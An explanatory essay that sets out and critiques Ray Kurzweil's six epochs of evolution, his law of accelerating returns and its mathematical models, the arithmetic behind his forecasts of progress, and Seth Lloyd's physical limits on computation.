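# Kurzweil's six epochs of evolution and the universe waking up

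## The six epochs and what is needed to follow them

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and writer on the future of technology, divides the history of the universe into six epochs, from the first atoms to a time when intelligence fills all matter. He holds that the major events in this history come at ever shorter intervals. The scheme includes his better-known prediction of a Singularity around 2045, when human beings will have merged with their machines.

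Kurzweil's interest in cosmic history grew out of product planning. The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of* traces his career from a computer he built in high school and programmed to compose piano music, through studies at MIT under the artificial intelligence pioneer Marvin Minsky, to the flatbed scanner, the first reading machine for the blind and a synthesizer that imitated orchestral instruments. He had concluded that most inventions fail because their timing is wrong, so he began to chart how fast computers, memory and communications were improving. In the 1990s he developed those charts into a general theory, the law of accelerating returns, according to which evolution and technology speed up because each stage supplies the tools for the next.

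### From atoms to merged minds

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) defines evolution as a process that creates patterns of increasing order, and he treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution. Each epoch is a stage of this process, distinguished by where information is stored and what processes it. He uses the word "indirection" to mean that evolution creates a capability in one epoch and then uses it to build the next. Later epochs still depend on earlier ones, as a brain depends on DNA and DNA depends on chemistry.

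**Epoch One, physics and chemistry.** Information is held in the structure of atoms. A few hundred thousand years after the Big Bang, electrons settled into orbits around nuclei, and the electrical structure of the resulting atoms let them bond into molecules. Carbon matters most in this epoch because it forms bonds in four directions, while most other elements form one to three. It can therefore build large three-dimensional molecules that hold a great deal of information, and these are the raw material of life. Kurzweil adds that the laws of physics had to be exactly right for this to happen. He notes that some people attribute this to divine design, while others appeal to the anthropic principle, the observation that only a universe that permits observers will contain anyone to ask why its laws are as they are.

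**The second epoch, biology,** began several billion years ago, when some carbon compounds became intricate enough to copy themselves. Living things eventually began storing information in DNA, which Kurzweil describes as a precise digital mechanism. DNA records the design of a whole system of other molecules, and copying it preserves the designs that worked. Small improvements could therefore accumulate over many generations, until DNA specified organisms with sense organs and nervous systems.

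In **Epoch Three (brains)**, information is also stored in neural patterns, and an animal can acquire it and act on it within a single lifetime. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, whom Kurzweil quotes, explained that natural selection has to try everything out in the world, while people can run "what if" experiments in their heads thousands of times faster. Brains began by recognizing patterns, which Kurzweil thinks is still most of what they do. Much later, humans gained the ability to build abstract models of the world and reason about them, which the next epoch requires.

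In **Epoch Four, technology**, humans used abstract thought and opposable thumbs to turn mental models into objects. Information moved outside the body, into the designs of hardware and eventually software. Simple mechanisms led to elaborate automata and then to computers, which can themselves sense, store and evaluate patterns. To show how the pace changed, Kurzweil compares the most advanced mammals, which added about a cubic inch of brain every hundred thousand years, with computers, whose capacity was doubling roughly every year. The comparison is loose because it sets a fixed increase against a doubling, and he concedes that neither brain size nor computing capacity determines how intelligent something is. Epoch Five becomes possible once technology masters the methods of biology, including human intelligence.

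In **Epoch Five**, technology merges with human intelligence, and information is held in brains and machines joined together. The human brain has about a hundred trillion connections, but they are slow. Its signals travel at about a hundred metres per second, while a machine's travel at nearly the speed of light. Machines can also pass on what they have learned far faster than people can through language. In 2005, Kurzweil proposed joining the two with billions of microscopic robots in the brain's capillaries, which would communicate with its neurons. He reasons that the biological part of a merged mind has a fixed capacity, while the machine part at least doubles every year. If the machine part began at a thousandth of the biological part's capacity, it would match it after ten doublings and be a thousand times larger after twenty. Nearly all thinking would then take place outside biology,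 and such an intelligence would no longer need a body suited to Earth.

In Kurzweil's Epoch Six, intelligence reorganises the matter and energy around it for computation and spreads outward from Earth. He describes this as the universe "waking up" and calls it the universe's destiny.

### The Singularity and the place of the present

Kurzweil's Singularity is a future period when technological change will be "so rapid, its impact so deep, that human life will be ...". He took the word from mathematics and physics, where it is associated with infinite quantities, but he says the growth he has in mind stays finite. He expects the Singularity to look like a rupture only to people who have not enhanced their minds.

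Kurzweil's definition of the Singularity requires people to merge with machines, but many people who use the word leave this out. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) collects statements from technology leaders, including Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman, that the Singularity had already begun. Kahn describes their shared idea as a turning point after which AI drives change faster than people can keep up, which is close to what Vinge meant in 1993.

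In 2005 Kurzweil wrote that humanity was in the early stages of the transition and that Epoch Five was several decades away. This implies that humanity was then in Epoch Four, though he did not say so explicitly. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he states that humans are in Epoch Four and that the transition is entering its culmination.

In the later book, Kurzweil also changes what marks the start of Epoch Five. In 2005 he wrote that the Singularity would begin with Epoch Five, as a result of the merger. In 2024 he wrote that Epoch Five will begin when a machine passes the Turing test, in which judges converse by text with a machine and with people and try to tell which is which. He expects this in 2029, followed by the connection of brains to computers in the 2030s and the Singularity around 2045, about sixteen years after the epoch begins. Passing the test is also different from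 merging humans with machines. In an undated interview with Big Think, Kurzweil said that both a machine intelligence equal to our own and the nanotechnology to put it inside our bodies and brains are required.

Whether Epoch Five has started depends on where the boundary is drawn. Rao (2026), in *AI has passed the Turing test*, reported that two language models had convinced people that they were human. On a lenient reading of the 2024 book, Epoch Five would then have started. Kurzweil's own reading is stricter, since his bet on the test with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor uses rules that he describes as much more difficult than other versions. Work on the merger itself is at the start-up stage. One start-up, Subsense, is working on a brain-computer interface that requires no surgery. Kurzweil joined it as an adviser in September 2026, according to Oreskovic (2026), in *AI visionary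 Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*. He sometimes talks as if the merger were already under way. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), he said of machines that handle language that "we created that", and that they are a way of expanding who we are.

Other changes between the two books are smaller. In the 2024 book, people merge with technology by linking the upper layers of the brain to virtual neurons in the cloud, with nanotechnology still in a supporting role. Kurzweil previously had computer capacity doubling every year, and now has price-performance, the computing power that a dollar buys, doubling about every sixteen months. The converted matter of Epoch Six is now called "computronium", meaning matter organised for the greatest possible density of computation. He also now introduces the scheme as an account of the basis of consciousness, whereas the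 earlier chapter introduced it as a history of patterns.

### Growth curves and logarithmic scales

Most of the dispute over Kurzweil's scheme concerns the shapes of curves, and small numbers are enough to tell them apart.

Linear growth adds the same amount at every step, while exponential growth multiplies by the same factor. Kurzweil illustrates exponential growth with a lake where the lily pads double every few days. The owner sees them covering less than 1 percent of the water and goes away for a few weeks. Seven doublings multiply the pads by 128, and the owner comes home to a covered lake and dead fish. Kurzweil thinks most forecasters make the same mistake, because a short enough piece of an exponential curve looks straight and they extend it as a straight line.

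An S-curve, or logistic curve, begins like an exponential and then levels off at a ceiling. Suppose the lake has room for 1,000 lily pads, and at each step the number of new pads equals the current number times the fraction of the lake still free. While the lake is nearly empty, the number of pads almost doubles at each step. As the lake gets close to full, the number of new pads falls toward zero.

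Hyperbolic growth, unlike exponential growth, passes every limit in a finite time. For example, the value of 10/(10 − t), where t is the number of steps, goes from 1 to 2 in five steps, from 2 to 4 in two and a half, and from 4 to 8 in one and a quarter. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into ten steps, and the value grows without bound as t approaches 10.

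| Step | Linear (add 1) | Exponential (double) | S-curve (ceiling 1,000) | Hyperbolic, 10/(10 − t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 16 | 1.7 |
| 6 | 7 | 64 | 62 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 9 | 256 | 226 | 5 |
| 9 | 10 | 512 | 401 | 10 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 | 641 | no finite value |
| 13 | 14 | 8,192 | 1,000 | – |

The exponential and the S-curve are almost the same through step 6, so someone with only those readings could not tell which curve they were on. The hyperbola is the lowest of the four curves at step 8 but overtakes the others just before step 10.

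The growth in Kurzweil's Singularity is exponential, so it is finite at every date, although he explains the word "singularity" with the function 1/x, a hyperbola. He also claims that some technologies show double exponential growth, in which the exponent itself grows exponentially, as in the series 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536. This series doubles faster and faster, but it is also finite at every step.

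Kurzweil often refers to the "knee of the curve", the stage at which exponential growth becomes noticeable. An exponential curve has no such point. Where it seems to turn upward depends on where the graph ends, because we judge height against the top of the page. Repeated doubling seems to turn upward around step 7 on a graph that stops at step 10, but around step 17 on one that stops at step 20. In 2005 Kurzweil thought technology was just reaching the knee. In 2024 he dated the sharply steepening part to the early 2020s.

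A logarithmic axis removes this illusion. On such an axis, equal distances stand for equal multiplications, so 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 are evenly spaced. If the vertical axis is logarithmic and time runs along an ordinary horizontal axis, exponential growth appears as a straight line. Kurzweil plots the price-performance of computing this way. By his figures, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing when he was writing the 2024 book as it had in 2005, which is between thirteen and fourteen doublings.

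Kurzweil charts cosmic history on log-log plots, in which both axes are logarithmic, with years before the present along the bottom and the time until the next great event up the side. This lets very unequal intervals fit on one page. His chart shows two billion years between the origin of life and the next event, and fourteen years between the personal computer and the World Wide Web. If the longer interval took up 20 centimetres on an ordinary axis, the shorter one would take up about a millionth of a millimetre.

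A straight line on a log-log plot does not indicate exponential growth. If events happened 1,000,000, 100,000, 10,000 and 1,000 years ago, the waits between them are 900,000, 90,000 and 9,000 years, and these three points lie on a straight line. But each wait is nine-tenths of the time that then remained until today. Waits that shrink in proportion to the time remaining indicate a hyperbola that reaches infinity today. The present cannot appear on such a chart, because a logarithmic axis has no zero.

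### Three claims in one story

Kurzweil presents the six epochs as a single story, but it combines a description of the past, a law meant to explain that past, and a forecast that he regards as good news. Any one of these could be wrong even if the others are right.

Kurzweil describes information moving into more and more capable stores, each built using the last, with the great events along the way coming faster and faster. The sequence from atoms to life to brains to tools is ordinary science. The acceleration is harder to establish because it depends on which events count as great. Geology and archaeology can date events, but choosing which ones to count requires a rule that does not favour recent ones. Kurzweil answers that many people's lists show the same trend, but the lists themselves need to be examined.

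The law also claims to explain why events crowd toward the present. They could do so for other reasons, such as people knowing and caring more about recent times. Evidence for Kurzweil's explanation would have to show that better tools measurably shorten the time to the next improvement. It would have to show this in biology as well as in computing, since the law covers both and a steady fall in the price of computing doesn't show how quickly mammals evolved.

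Kurzweil's argument for the forecast assumes that the law will keep holding in conditions nobody has observed, and that physics permits what he describes. The forecast could still come true without the law if companies built the machines and people chose to merge with them for reasons unrelated to the history of the cosmos. Whether this future would be good is a separate question. In 2005 Kurzweil called the Singularity neither utopian nor dystopian and warned that it would also amplify destructive inclinations, yet he described the intelligence of the last epoch as "exquisitely sublime". In 2024 he expected life on Earth to change profoundly for the better by 2045, provided that humanity deals with the dangers along the way. No chart can show that a universe full of intelligence would be better than the present one, and a reader could accept all his dates and doublings and still regard the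 end of mainly biological humanity as a loss.

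## The law of accelerating returns, 1990 to 2001

Kurzweil was already forecasting specific technologies in the 1980s, before he claimed to have found a law behind them. His first book, *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), contained predictions for the 1990s and 2000s. Its predictions ended with machine intelligence becoming indistinguishable from a person's in the first half of the 21st century. Kurzweil later wrote that he had found it difficult to look beyond that point.

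Kurzweil wrote *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in 1998 and published it the next year. The book includes the law of accelerating returns under that name. In this first version, the interval between important events becomes exponentially shorter as order increases exponentially. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) gave a fuller account, listing the steps of the argument, plotting a century of calculating machines and offering a mathematical model of their progress. Kurzweil reworked the model in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his 2005 book.

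### The steps of the argument

The law starts from positive feedback. Evolution uses the methods produced in one stage to create the next, so each stage should arrive more quickly than the last. Kurzweil's main biological example is DNA, whose record of working designs made later evolutionary "experiments" faster. His example from technology is the computer, which engineers first designed on paper and assembled by hand. Later engineers used computers to work out much of the design of new ones.

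Kurzweil concludes that the rate of progress in an evolutionary process increases exponentially. Order, meaning how well the information in the process fits a purpose, increases with it. So do what he calls the "returns" of the process, such as its speed, cost-effectiveness or overall power. The computing speed that a dollar buys is one such return.

In the second feedback loop, people spend more on improving a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, and Kurzweil holds that this makes the growth rate itself grow exponentially. He had seen something similar at his own speech recognition company, where each slightly more intelligent version of the software raised sales. The previous version would then sell for perhaps a quarter of the price, and the company couldn't give away the one before that. To show that resources were growing, he cited high-technology venture capital, which rose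 from just over $1 billion in 1995 to about $15 billion in 1999. Those were the last years before the dot-com crash, so they are a poor guide to any lasting trend.

A single paradigm, such as making transistors smaller, follows an S-curve and eventually levels off. In the last step of his argument, Kurzweil argues that a new paradigm then takes over and starts its own S-curve, so the whole process keeps growing exponentially. In an essay in *celebrating* (Kurzweil, 2020), a collection for the fifteenth anniversary of *The Singularity Is Near*, he describes how this happened with vacuum tubes. Engineers in the 1950s kept shrinking the tubes until they could no longer maintain a vacuum inside them. By about 1960, transistors already had a strong market in portable radios, and computer makers could turn to them.

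Kurzweil's argument depends heavily on new paradigms replacing old ones, which feedback within a paradigm does not guarantee. He contrasts the usual case of limited growth, rabbits multiplying in Australia until they run short of food and space, with evolution, whose resources he considers "relatively unbounded". One resource is the order that evolution has already built up. The other is the "chaos" of its surroundings, which supplies new options through mutation and changing environments in biology, and through human ingenuity and changing markets in technology. But having many options does not ensure that one of them will be better than the method in use. Past handovers in computing are some evidence that more will follow, though they don't establish that a successor always exists. Critics have fitted S-curves to the whole of Kurzweil's history as well as to its parts.

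The list of steps in the 2001 essay does not mention epochs. Kurzweil explicitly connects the law to them in *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*, a condensed version he wrote for Edge, an online magazine of science and ideas. He writes that each epoch has progressed faster by building on the products of the one before, which makes the law his explanation for progress through the six epochs.

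### What Kurzweil means by order

Under Kurzweil's law, evolution increases order, which he defines as "information that fits a purpose". He distinguishes order from regularity because an alternating string such as 010101 is perfectly regular but carries no information after the first couple of digits. He also distinguishes it from information in general. A recording of radiation levels from space is information, but a recording twice as long has no deeper order.

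The purpose is survival for living things and making money for a computer program that evolves stock market investment strategies. Order usually increases with complexity, but it can also increase when complexity falls. A scientific theory that unites several earlier ones is simpler than they are, but it has more order because it better serves the purpose of explaining the world.

This definition works for many individual cases. An engineer can say that one jet engine has more order than another if it burns less fuel for the same thrust. The definition is harder to apply to Kurzweil's claim that order has increased exponentially across all of evolution. An exponential claim requires a quantity that can be measured at different times, and survival, fuel efficiency and profit have no common unit. Kurzweil accepts in his 2005 book that order is harder to measure than complexity and that each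 situation needs its own measure of success. He suggests economic success as the measure for technology, but the history of bacteria has no equivalent.

Even within biology, this measure of order is unclear. Bacteria have survived for billions of years, so if the purpose is survival, mammals are not obviously better suited to it. Kurzweil also holds that asteroid strikes temporarily increase chaos but end up deepening the order that evolution creates. If a mass extinction counts as a long-run gain in order, it is hard to say what would count as a loss.

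Another objection is that the law seems to break the second law of thermodynamics, by which disorder in a closed system cannot decrease. Kurzweil rightly answers that evolution does not take place in a closed system, so order can increase in living things and machines while disorder increases around them. This shows that order can increase, but not how fast it should.

### Forty-nine machines

Kurzweil's evidence is best for computing, because he has a unit for measuring progress there. He took 49 well-known calculators and computers from across the 20th century and calculated how many instructions per second each delivered for $1,000, adjusted for inflation. He preferred this measure to the number of transistors on a chip because it also reflects improvements in how engineers organise a computer, such as pipelining, in which a processor starts the next instruction before finishing the last.

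He plotted the machines on a logarithmic scale, and the points curved upward rather than forming the straight line that exponential growth would have produced. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950 and every two years between 1950 and 1966, and by 2001 it was doubling every year.

The machines belong to five successive technologies:

1. electromechanical calculators, such as those that the US Census used in 1890 and 1900;
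2. computers built from relays, which are switches worked by electromagnets, including machines for wartime codebreaking;
3. vacuum-tube computers, one of which CBS used to predict Eisenhower's election as president;
4. computers made with separate transistors, which engineers used in the first space launches;
5. integrated circuits, which put many transistors on one chip.

Only the fifth of these comes under Moore's law, the observation by Intel's Gordon Moore that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling about every two years. Randy Isaac, head of basic science at IBM, had suggested that Moore's law was just a set of expectations and goals that the chip industry worked towards. Such goals can't explain the progress of census tabulators and vacuum tubes, so Kurzweil had good reason to look for a broader cause. He expected that chip-makers would run out of room to shrink transistors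 by 2019 and that three-dimensional circuits would become the sixth paradigm.

The curve Kurzweil fitted to the machines is S = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11), where S is calculations per second for $1,000. The formula gives one calculation in about 28 hours for 1900 and 2.5 billion calculations per second for 2000. The implied doubling time shrinks from about 4.1 years in 1900 to 2.2 in 1950 and 1.2 in 2000, roughly matching the figures he quotes.

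The chart warrants some caution because Kurzweil describes its machines as famous, and a computer may have become famous for being unusually good for its time. The curve also has three constants that he could adjust to suit the data, so a close fit to the 20th century supports his projections for the 21st less than it appears to. From 2000 onward, his projections switch to the simpler calculations that neural networks use, which he estimates are at least a hundred times cheaper than conventional ones. He equates this difference to about six years of progress.

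Kurzweil used the curve to predict when computers would reach the capacity of the human brain. He estimated that capacity at 20 million billion calculations per second, based on 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second in each connection. On his curve, $1,000 buys that much computing around 2023 and the equivalent of 10 billion brains around 2049. He points out that a large error in the brain estimate would move these dates by only a few years. That is true if the curve is right, since a thousandfold error is about ten doublings, or about ten years when capacity doubles annually.

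### Deriving the curve

Kurzweil's mathematical model is meant to explain why the chart has this shape. It has two main quantities. V is the computing power that a given amount of money buys, and W is the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers. The model begins with two assumptions, in which *a* and *b* are constants:

- Computing power is proportional to knowledge: V = aW.
- Knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power: dW/dt = bV.

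Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = abW, so knowledge grows in proportion to how much already exists. The solution is W = W₀e^(abt), where W₀ is the knowledge at the start and e is about 2.718. This is ordinary exponential growth, and computing power grows in the same way. If ab is 0.1 per year, both double about every seven years.

To make the pace increase, Kurzweil adds a third assumption, that spending on computation also grows exponentially. If N is spending, then N = N₀e^(gt), where g is its growth rate. New knowledge now depends on all the computing power in use, which is spending multiplied by the power each dollar buys, so dW/dt = bNV. The solution becomes

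W = W₀ exp[(abN₀/g)(e^(gt) − 1)],

where exp[x] means e to the power x. One exponential now sits inside the exponent of another, which makes the growth double exponential. Suppose that knowledge starts out doubling every seven years, as before, and that spending doubles every ten. After ten years the doubling time of knowledge has shrunk to three and a half years, and after twenty it is less than two.

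The 2001 essay contains a mistake here. Kurzweil calls its final formula a double exponential, but it reduces to e^(kt²), where k is a constant. This grows faster than an exponential but much slower than a double exponential, which has e^t in the exponent. When t is 10, t² is 100, while e^t is about 22,000. The 2005 appendix has the correct solution.

The model's results depend most on its second assumption, that a unit of computing power always produces the same amount of useful knowledge, however much engineers already know. Growth is exponential only if this holds. If the easy discoveries come first, later ones will take more computing power. If the rate of discovery rises only with the square root of existing knowledge, for instance, growth at constant spending is no longer exponential, and exponentially rising spending produces exponential rather than double exponential growth. If the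 rate instead rises with the square of knowledge, knowledge in the model becomes infinite at a finite date.

| Rate of new knowledge rises with | Constant spending | Exponentially growing spending |
|---|---|---|
| Square root of W | growth like t² | exponential |
| W (Kurzweil's assumption) | exponential | double exponential |
| W² | infinite at a finite date | infinite at an earlier date |

Kurzweil considers his assumptions cautious. He argues that inventions tend to multiply one another's effects, so computing power should rise faster than in simple proportion to knowledge. For example, a better circuit design and a better algorithm that each double a computer's speed make it four times as fast together. But any relation in which the growth rate rises with a power of W greater than one leads to infinity, as the bottom row of the table shows. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*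 works through such cases and rejects them, because Kurzweil finds it hard to imagine infinite knowledge in a world of finite matter and energy and because the data look double exponential to him. Both reasons come from outside the model, and they leave him with a relation he considers an understatement.

The appendix derives double exponential growth a second way, without mentioning spending. Kurzweil compares knowledge to a network such as the internet. If the internet doubles in size, it becomes more useful to each user, but less than twice as useful. He takes the value to each user to be proportional to the logarithm of the number of users, n, which makes the value of the whole network proportional to n × log(n). Applying this to knowledge, he writes dW/dt = W + W ln W, where ln is the natural logarithm. He gives the solution as exp(e^t), which is slightly off, since that function solves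 the equation without its first term. The full equation has solutions of the form exp(Ce^t − 1), where C is a constant, and for any positive C these are also double exponential. The error therefore doesn't change the mathematical conclusion, but the argument lacks evidence that ideas add to one another's value in the way that internet users do.

Kurzweil's first derivation conflicts with his own chart. In the model, the growth rate of computing power is proportional to spending. According to the fitted curve, that growth rate was 3.4 times as high in 2000 as in 1900, so spending should also have risen by a factor of 3.4. In 2005 Kurzweil put the resources available for computation at about a trillion dollars a year. Dividing by 3.4 gives annual spending of around $300 billion in 1900, when the earliest machines on his chart were counting the US census. Actual spending must have grown by far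 more than a factor of 3.4, so the growth rate responded far less than the model requires. The upward curve may be real, but rising spending doesn't explain it in the way Kurzweil proposes.

### Twenty thousand years of progress

Kurzweil also applies the law to technical progress as a whole. He writes that the paradigm-shift rate is doubling about every decade, so the time a paradigm shift takes is halving. He concludes that the 21st century will see about 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of progress in 2000.

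The century's total depends on how the rate is counted within each decade. If the rate doubles every decade and each decade is counted at its final rate, the total is 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + ... + 1,024), or 20,460 years. This overstates the total, because the rate is below its final value for nearly all of each decade. If the rate rises smoothly, still doubling each decade, the total is 10/ln 2 × (2¹⁰ − 1), or about 14,760 years.

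| Method of counting | 20th century | 21st century | Time to make the next 100 years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each decade at its final rate | 20 years | 20,460 years | 25 years |
| Smooth doubling | 14 years | 14,760 years | 30 years |
| Each decade at its starting rate | 10 years | 10,230 years | 34 years |

The top row matches what Kurzweil published. He wrote in 2001 that a century of progress would take only 25 years, and in 2005 that the 20th century had amounted to about 20 years of progress at the rate of 2000. The 2001 essay gave 25 years for the 20th century. Whichever method is used, the 21st century comes out 1,024 times as eventful as the 20th because the rate of progress doubles every decade. This agrees with Kurzweil's factor of about a thousand.

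Kurzweil's figures do not all come from the same calculation. In the 2005 book, he wrote that the next twenty years' worth of progress would take fourteen years, and the twenty after that only seven. The method behind the top row would give ten years and five. Smooth doubling gives about twelve and a half and six and a half, which is closer to his figures.

The historian Michael Bess argues in *Appendix L* that this sequence becomes absurd if followed literally. If each step takes half as long as the last, the steps take 14, 7, 3.5 years and so on, which never add up to more than 28 years, so unlimited progress would arrive by 2028. This is a fair warning against extending the sequence, but a rate of progress that doubles every decade does not produce that sequence. With smooth doubling, the third and fourth sets of twenty years' progress take about four and a half and three and a half years,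 and progress stays finite at every date.

*How Much Progress?*, a blog post from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, raises a different objection, based on past progress. It calculates that 20,000 years of progress in a century implies growth of about 7 percent a year, which means doubling roughly every ten years. At that rate, each decade adds as much as all earlier time put together. People would therefore have made as much progress between 1992 and 2002 as between 1,000,000 BC and 1992, a period that includes farming, writing and most of modern medicine. *How Much Progress?* concludes that this is impossible on any reasonable definition of progress.

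This disproves a constant doubling time of ten years, but Kurzweil says that the acceleration has itself been increasing, and his examples fit a much slower start. He says a paradigm shift took a century or two around the year 1000 and a few years around 2000, so the time halved only about five times in a thousand years. The objection still has some force, because Kurzweil equates the progress of the whole 20th century with about 20 years at the rate of 2000. This implies that 25 years at that rate would bring more progress than the century that produced the aeroplane, antibiotics and the computer.

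The argument then depends on whether the rate was doubling every decade by 2000. Exponential growth supports Kurzweil's conclusion only if the growth rate is high enough. In a later series of posts on the Singularity, CITP gives the example of a savings account at 1 percent interest, which grows exponentially without ever producing a "wealth explosion".

Kurzweil explains where he got his rate in a note to the 2005 book. He looked at how long a quarter of the US population took to adopt each of six inventions. The telephone took 35 years, radio 31 and the World Wide Web only 7. From the telephone to radio, the adoption time fell by 0.58 percent for each year between the two inventions. The decline was about as slow from radio to television. It then rose to 1 percent a year from television to the personal computer, 2.6 percent from the computer to the mobile phone, and 7.4 percent from the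 mobile phone to the Web. A decline of 7.4 percent a year halves the adoption time in about nine years, which is the source of the doubling every decade.

The doubling time therefore comes from a single pair of inventions. From radio to the Web, the average decline was 1.6 percent a year, which would double the rate of progress only about every 43 years. If that average continued, the 21st century would bring about 250 years of progress. At the last pair's pace, it would bring over 28,000. According to the note, which contains no such total, eleven doublings will make the rate at the end of the century about 2,000 times the rate in 2000, and the true increase will be greater because the acceleration will continue to build.

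Adoption times measure how quickly people take up a product, not how long it takes to invent. The Web spread quickly partly because many households already had the telephone lines and personal computers it ran on. This is feedback of the kind Kurzweil describes, since one technology prepared the way for the next. But a new drug or energy source may take decades to develop, however quickly people adopt it afterwards. Kurzweil assumes that adoption tracks progress in general. Without an independent unit of progress, nobody can check this assumption, and "20,000 years" has no definite meaning beyond the adoption data.

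### From computers to all evolution

Kurzweil says that the law holds for "any true evolutionary process", but the evidence in his 2001 essay from outside computing comes mainly from other information technologies. Critics of the Human Genome Project had calculated that it would take thousands of years at the speed of the first machines, yet the researchers finished slightly ahead of their fifteen-year schedule. Kurzweil also reports that the power of wireless communication was doubling every 10 to 11 months, and that engineers were shrinking the working parts of many technologies by a factor of 5.6 in each dimension every decade.

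These examples show that computing is not a unique case, but Kurzweil chose the technologies himself. In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson complains that Kurzweil sees curves like Moore's law everywhere, from economic output to the resolution of brain scans. A reviewer on the forum LessWrong, in *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity Is Near*, suspects him of cherry-picking, since plenty of technologies have not followed the law. A fairer test would start with a list of technologies compiled by someone who didn't know how fast each had improved.

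Early on, Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and virtual reality pioneer, doubted that software was improving the way hardware was. Kurzweil replied in Edge's *One Half an Argument* with an example from speech recognition, his own field. He compared a 1985 program, which cost $5,000, had a vocabulary of 1,000 words, required three hours of training and could not follow continuous speech, with a later one that sold for $50. This dramatic improvement answers the charge that software had stood still. But comparing two products can't show that the growth between them was exponential, because many other kinds of curve could fit the same two points.

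The Yale computer scientist Drew McDermott questioned the logic of Kurzweil's case in *Kurzweil's argument for the success of AI* (2006). The AI researcher Ben Goertzel responded the following year, and Proulx (2007) summarised the exchange. McDermott's first criticism is that Kurzweil offers no proof of his claims. Kurzweil has defended his method, though not in reply to McDermott, by arguing that his models are valid on theoretical grounds and also match 20th-century data. For computing, the claim about the data is reasonable up to 2001. The theoretical claim is weaker, because the equations produce double exponential growth only from assumptions that he did not test separately.

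When Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves attacked the idea of an approaching Singularity, Kurzweil (2011) objected in *Kurzweil responds* that they cited only his 2001 essay and did not address his 2005 book. The complaint has some merit, because the book corrects the essay's mathematics and explains where the ten-year doubling comes from. However, the book does not supply a unit for progress or order, and its equations are still about computers.

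Applying those equations to biology is harder than Kurzweil suggests. In the appendix, he describes the formulas as similar for other aspects of evolution. For living things, W might stand for the useful designs recorded in DNA, but it isn't clear what V would be or how a biologist would measure it. In the first derivation, growth is double exponential because the research budget grows when the last product sold well, and nature has no obvious equivalent of such a budget.

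Kurzweil's evidence for acceleration in biology is a series of dates. The first steps, such as primitive cells, took billions of years. Major changes took tens of millions of years during the Cambrian explosion, when most of the basic animal body plans appeared. Human-like species developed over millions of years, and *Homo sapiens* over hundreds of thousands. The intervals get shorter, but the series starts with events that concern all life on Earth and ends with the origin of a single species. Other species formed in the recent past, and many formed quickly in the distant past. A series that ended with a different animal or counted every new species could therefore show a different pattern.

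## Epoch six: intelligence filling the universe

Kurzweil expects the law of accelerating returns to hold until the matter around Earth is computing about as fast as physics allows. In Epoch Six, intelligence spreads outward to find more matter. He introduced this idea in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, returned to it in his 2001 essay, and the next year presented it at a meeting where other speakers had discussed cosmology. Kurzweil (2002), in *The Intelligent Universe*, complained that people treat intelligence as froth with no effect on how the universe turns out. As a counterexample, he noted that large asteroids have struck Earth every few tens of millions of years and apparently changed the course of evolution, but he expects engineers to detect and destroy the next one.

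Destroying an asteroid breaks no law of physics, and Kurzweil doesn't claim that later feats will break any. In 2001 he wrote that intelligence would appear to be more powerful than physics, then corrected "physics" to "cosmology". "Smart matter", his term for matter full of intelligent processes, would still obey the laws of nature but would exploit their subtlest consequences to control gravity and other large-scale forces.

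By "saturating" matter with intelligence, Kurzweil means using it for computation as well as physics permits. Engineers can work towards this by making components smaller, which is how chips have mostly improved, or by using more material. He expects the second method to take over when components can shrink no further. His dates for the whole process are these:

| Date | What Kurzweil expects |
|---|---|
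| 2045 | The machine intelligence created in one year is a billion times all human intelligence today |
| 2080 | $1,000 buys 10⁴² calculations per second |
| About 2100 | Civilisation as a whole has about 10⁶⁹ calculations per second |
| Early 22nd century | Computing in the solar system reaches its limit, between 10⁷⁰ and 10⁸⁰ |
| Before 2200 (2005 book) or within 300 years (2002 talk) | Intelligence saturates the universe, if it can get round the speed of light |
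| Billions of years from now | Intelligence saturates the part it can reach, if it can't |

### What a kilogram could compute

Kurzweil takes his upper limit from Seth Lloyd, a professor at MIT who worked out the fastest possible computer from a few constants of nature. Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), began with a single logical operation, such as changing a 0 to a 1. To perform it, a physical system has to move into a state that is fully distinguishable from the one it was in. Quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for this, which is shorter the more energy the system has:

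Δt ≥ πħ/2E

Here E is the system's average energy and ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. The system can therefore perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second. One joule, roughly the energy it takes to lift an apple a metre, allows about 6 × 10³³ operations per second.

A kilogram of matter can supply at most about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules (from E = mc²), which limits a one-kilogram computer to 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Dividing the work among more processors doesn't raise the total, because each gets less energy and runs proportionally slower.

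Kurzweil correctly rounds the result to about 5 × 10⁵⁰, but he gives the formula as πE/h, where E is the energy and h is Planck's constant. Lloyd's formula equals 4E/h, since ħ is h/2π. Kurzweil's version would give 4.3 × 10⁵⁰, which is close enough for his purposes.

All the mass of such a machine would have turned into energy, at a temperature of close to a billion degrees. Kurzweil compares this to a thermonuclear explosion, but even a hydrogen bomb converts less than 1 percent of its fuel's mass into energy. Lloyd warns that engineers may never reach his limits, however ingenious they become. The true limits may also be lower. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* (2005) takes gravity into account and arrives at a limit a thousand times below Lloyd's for parallel operations and a billion times below it for sequential ones.

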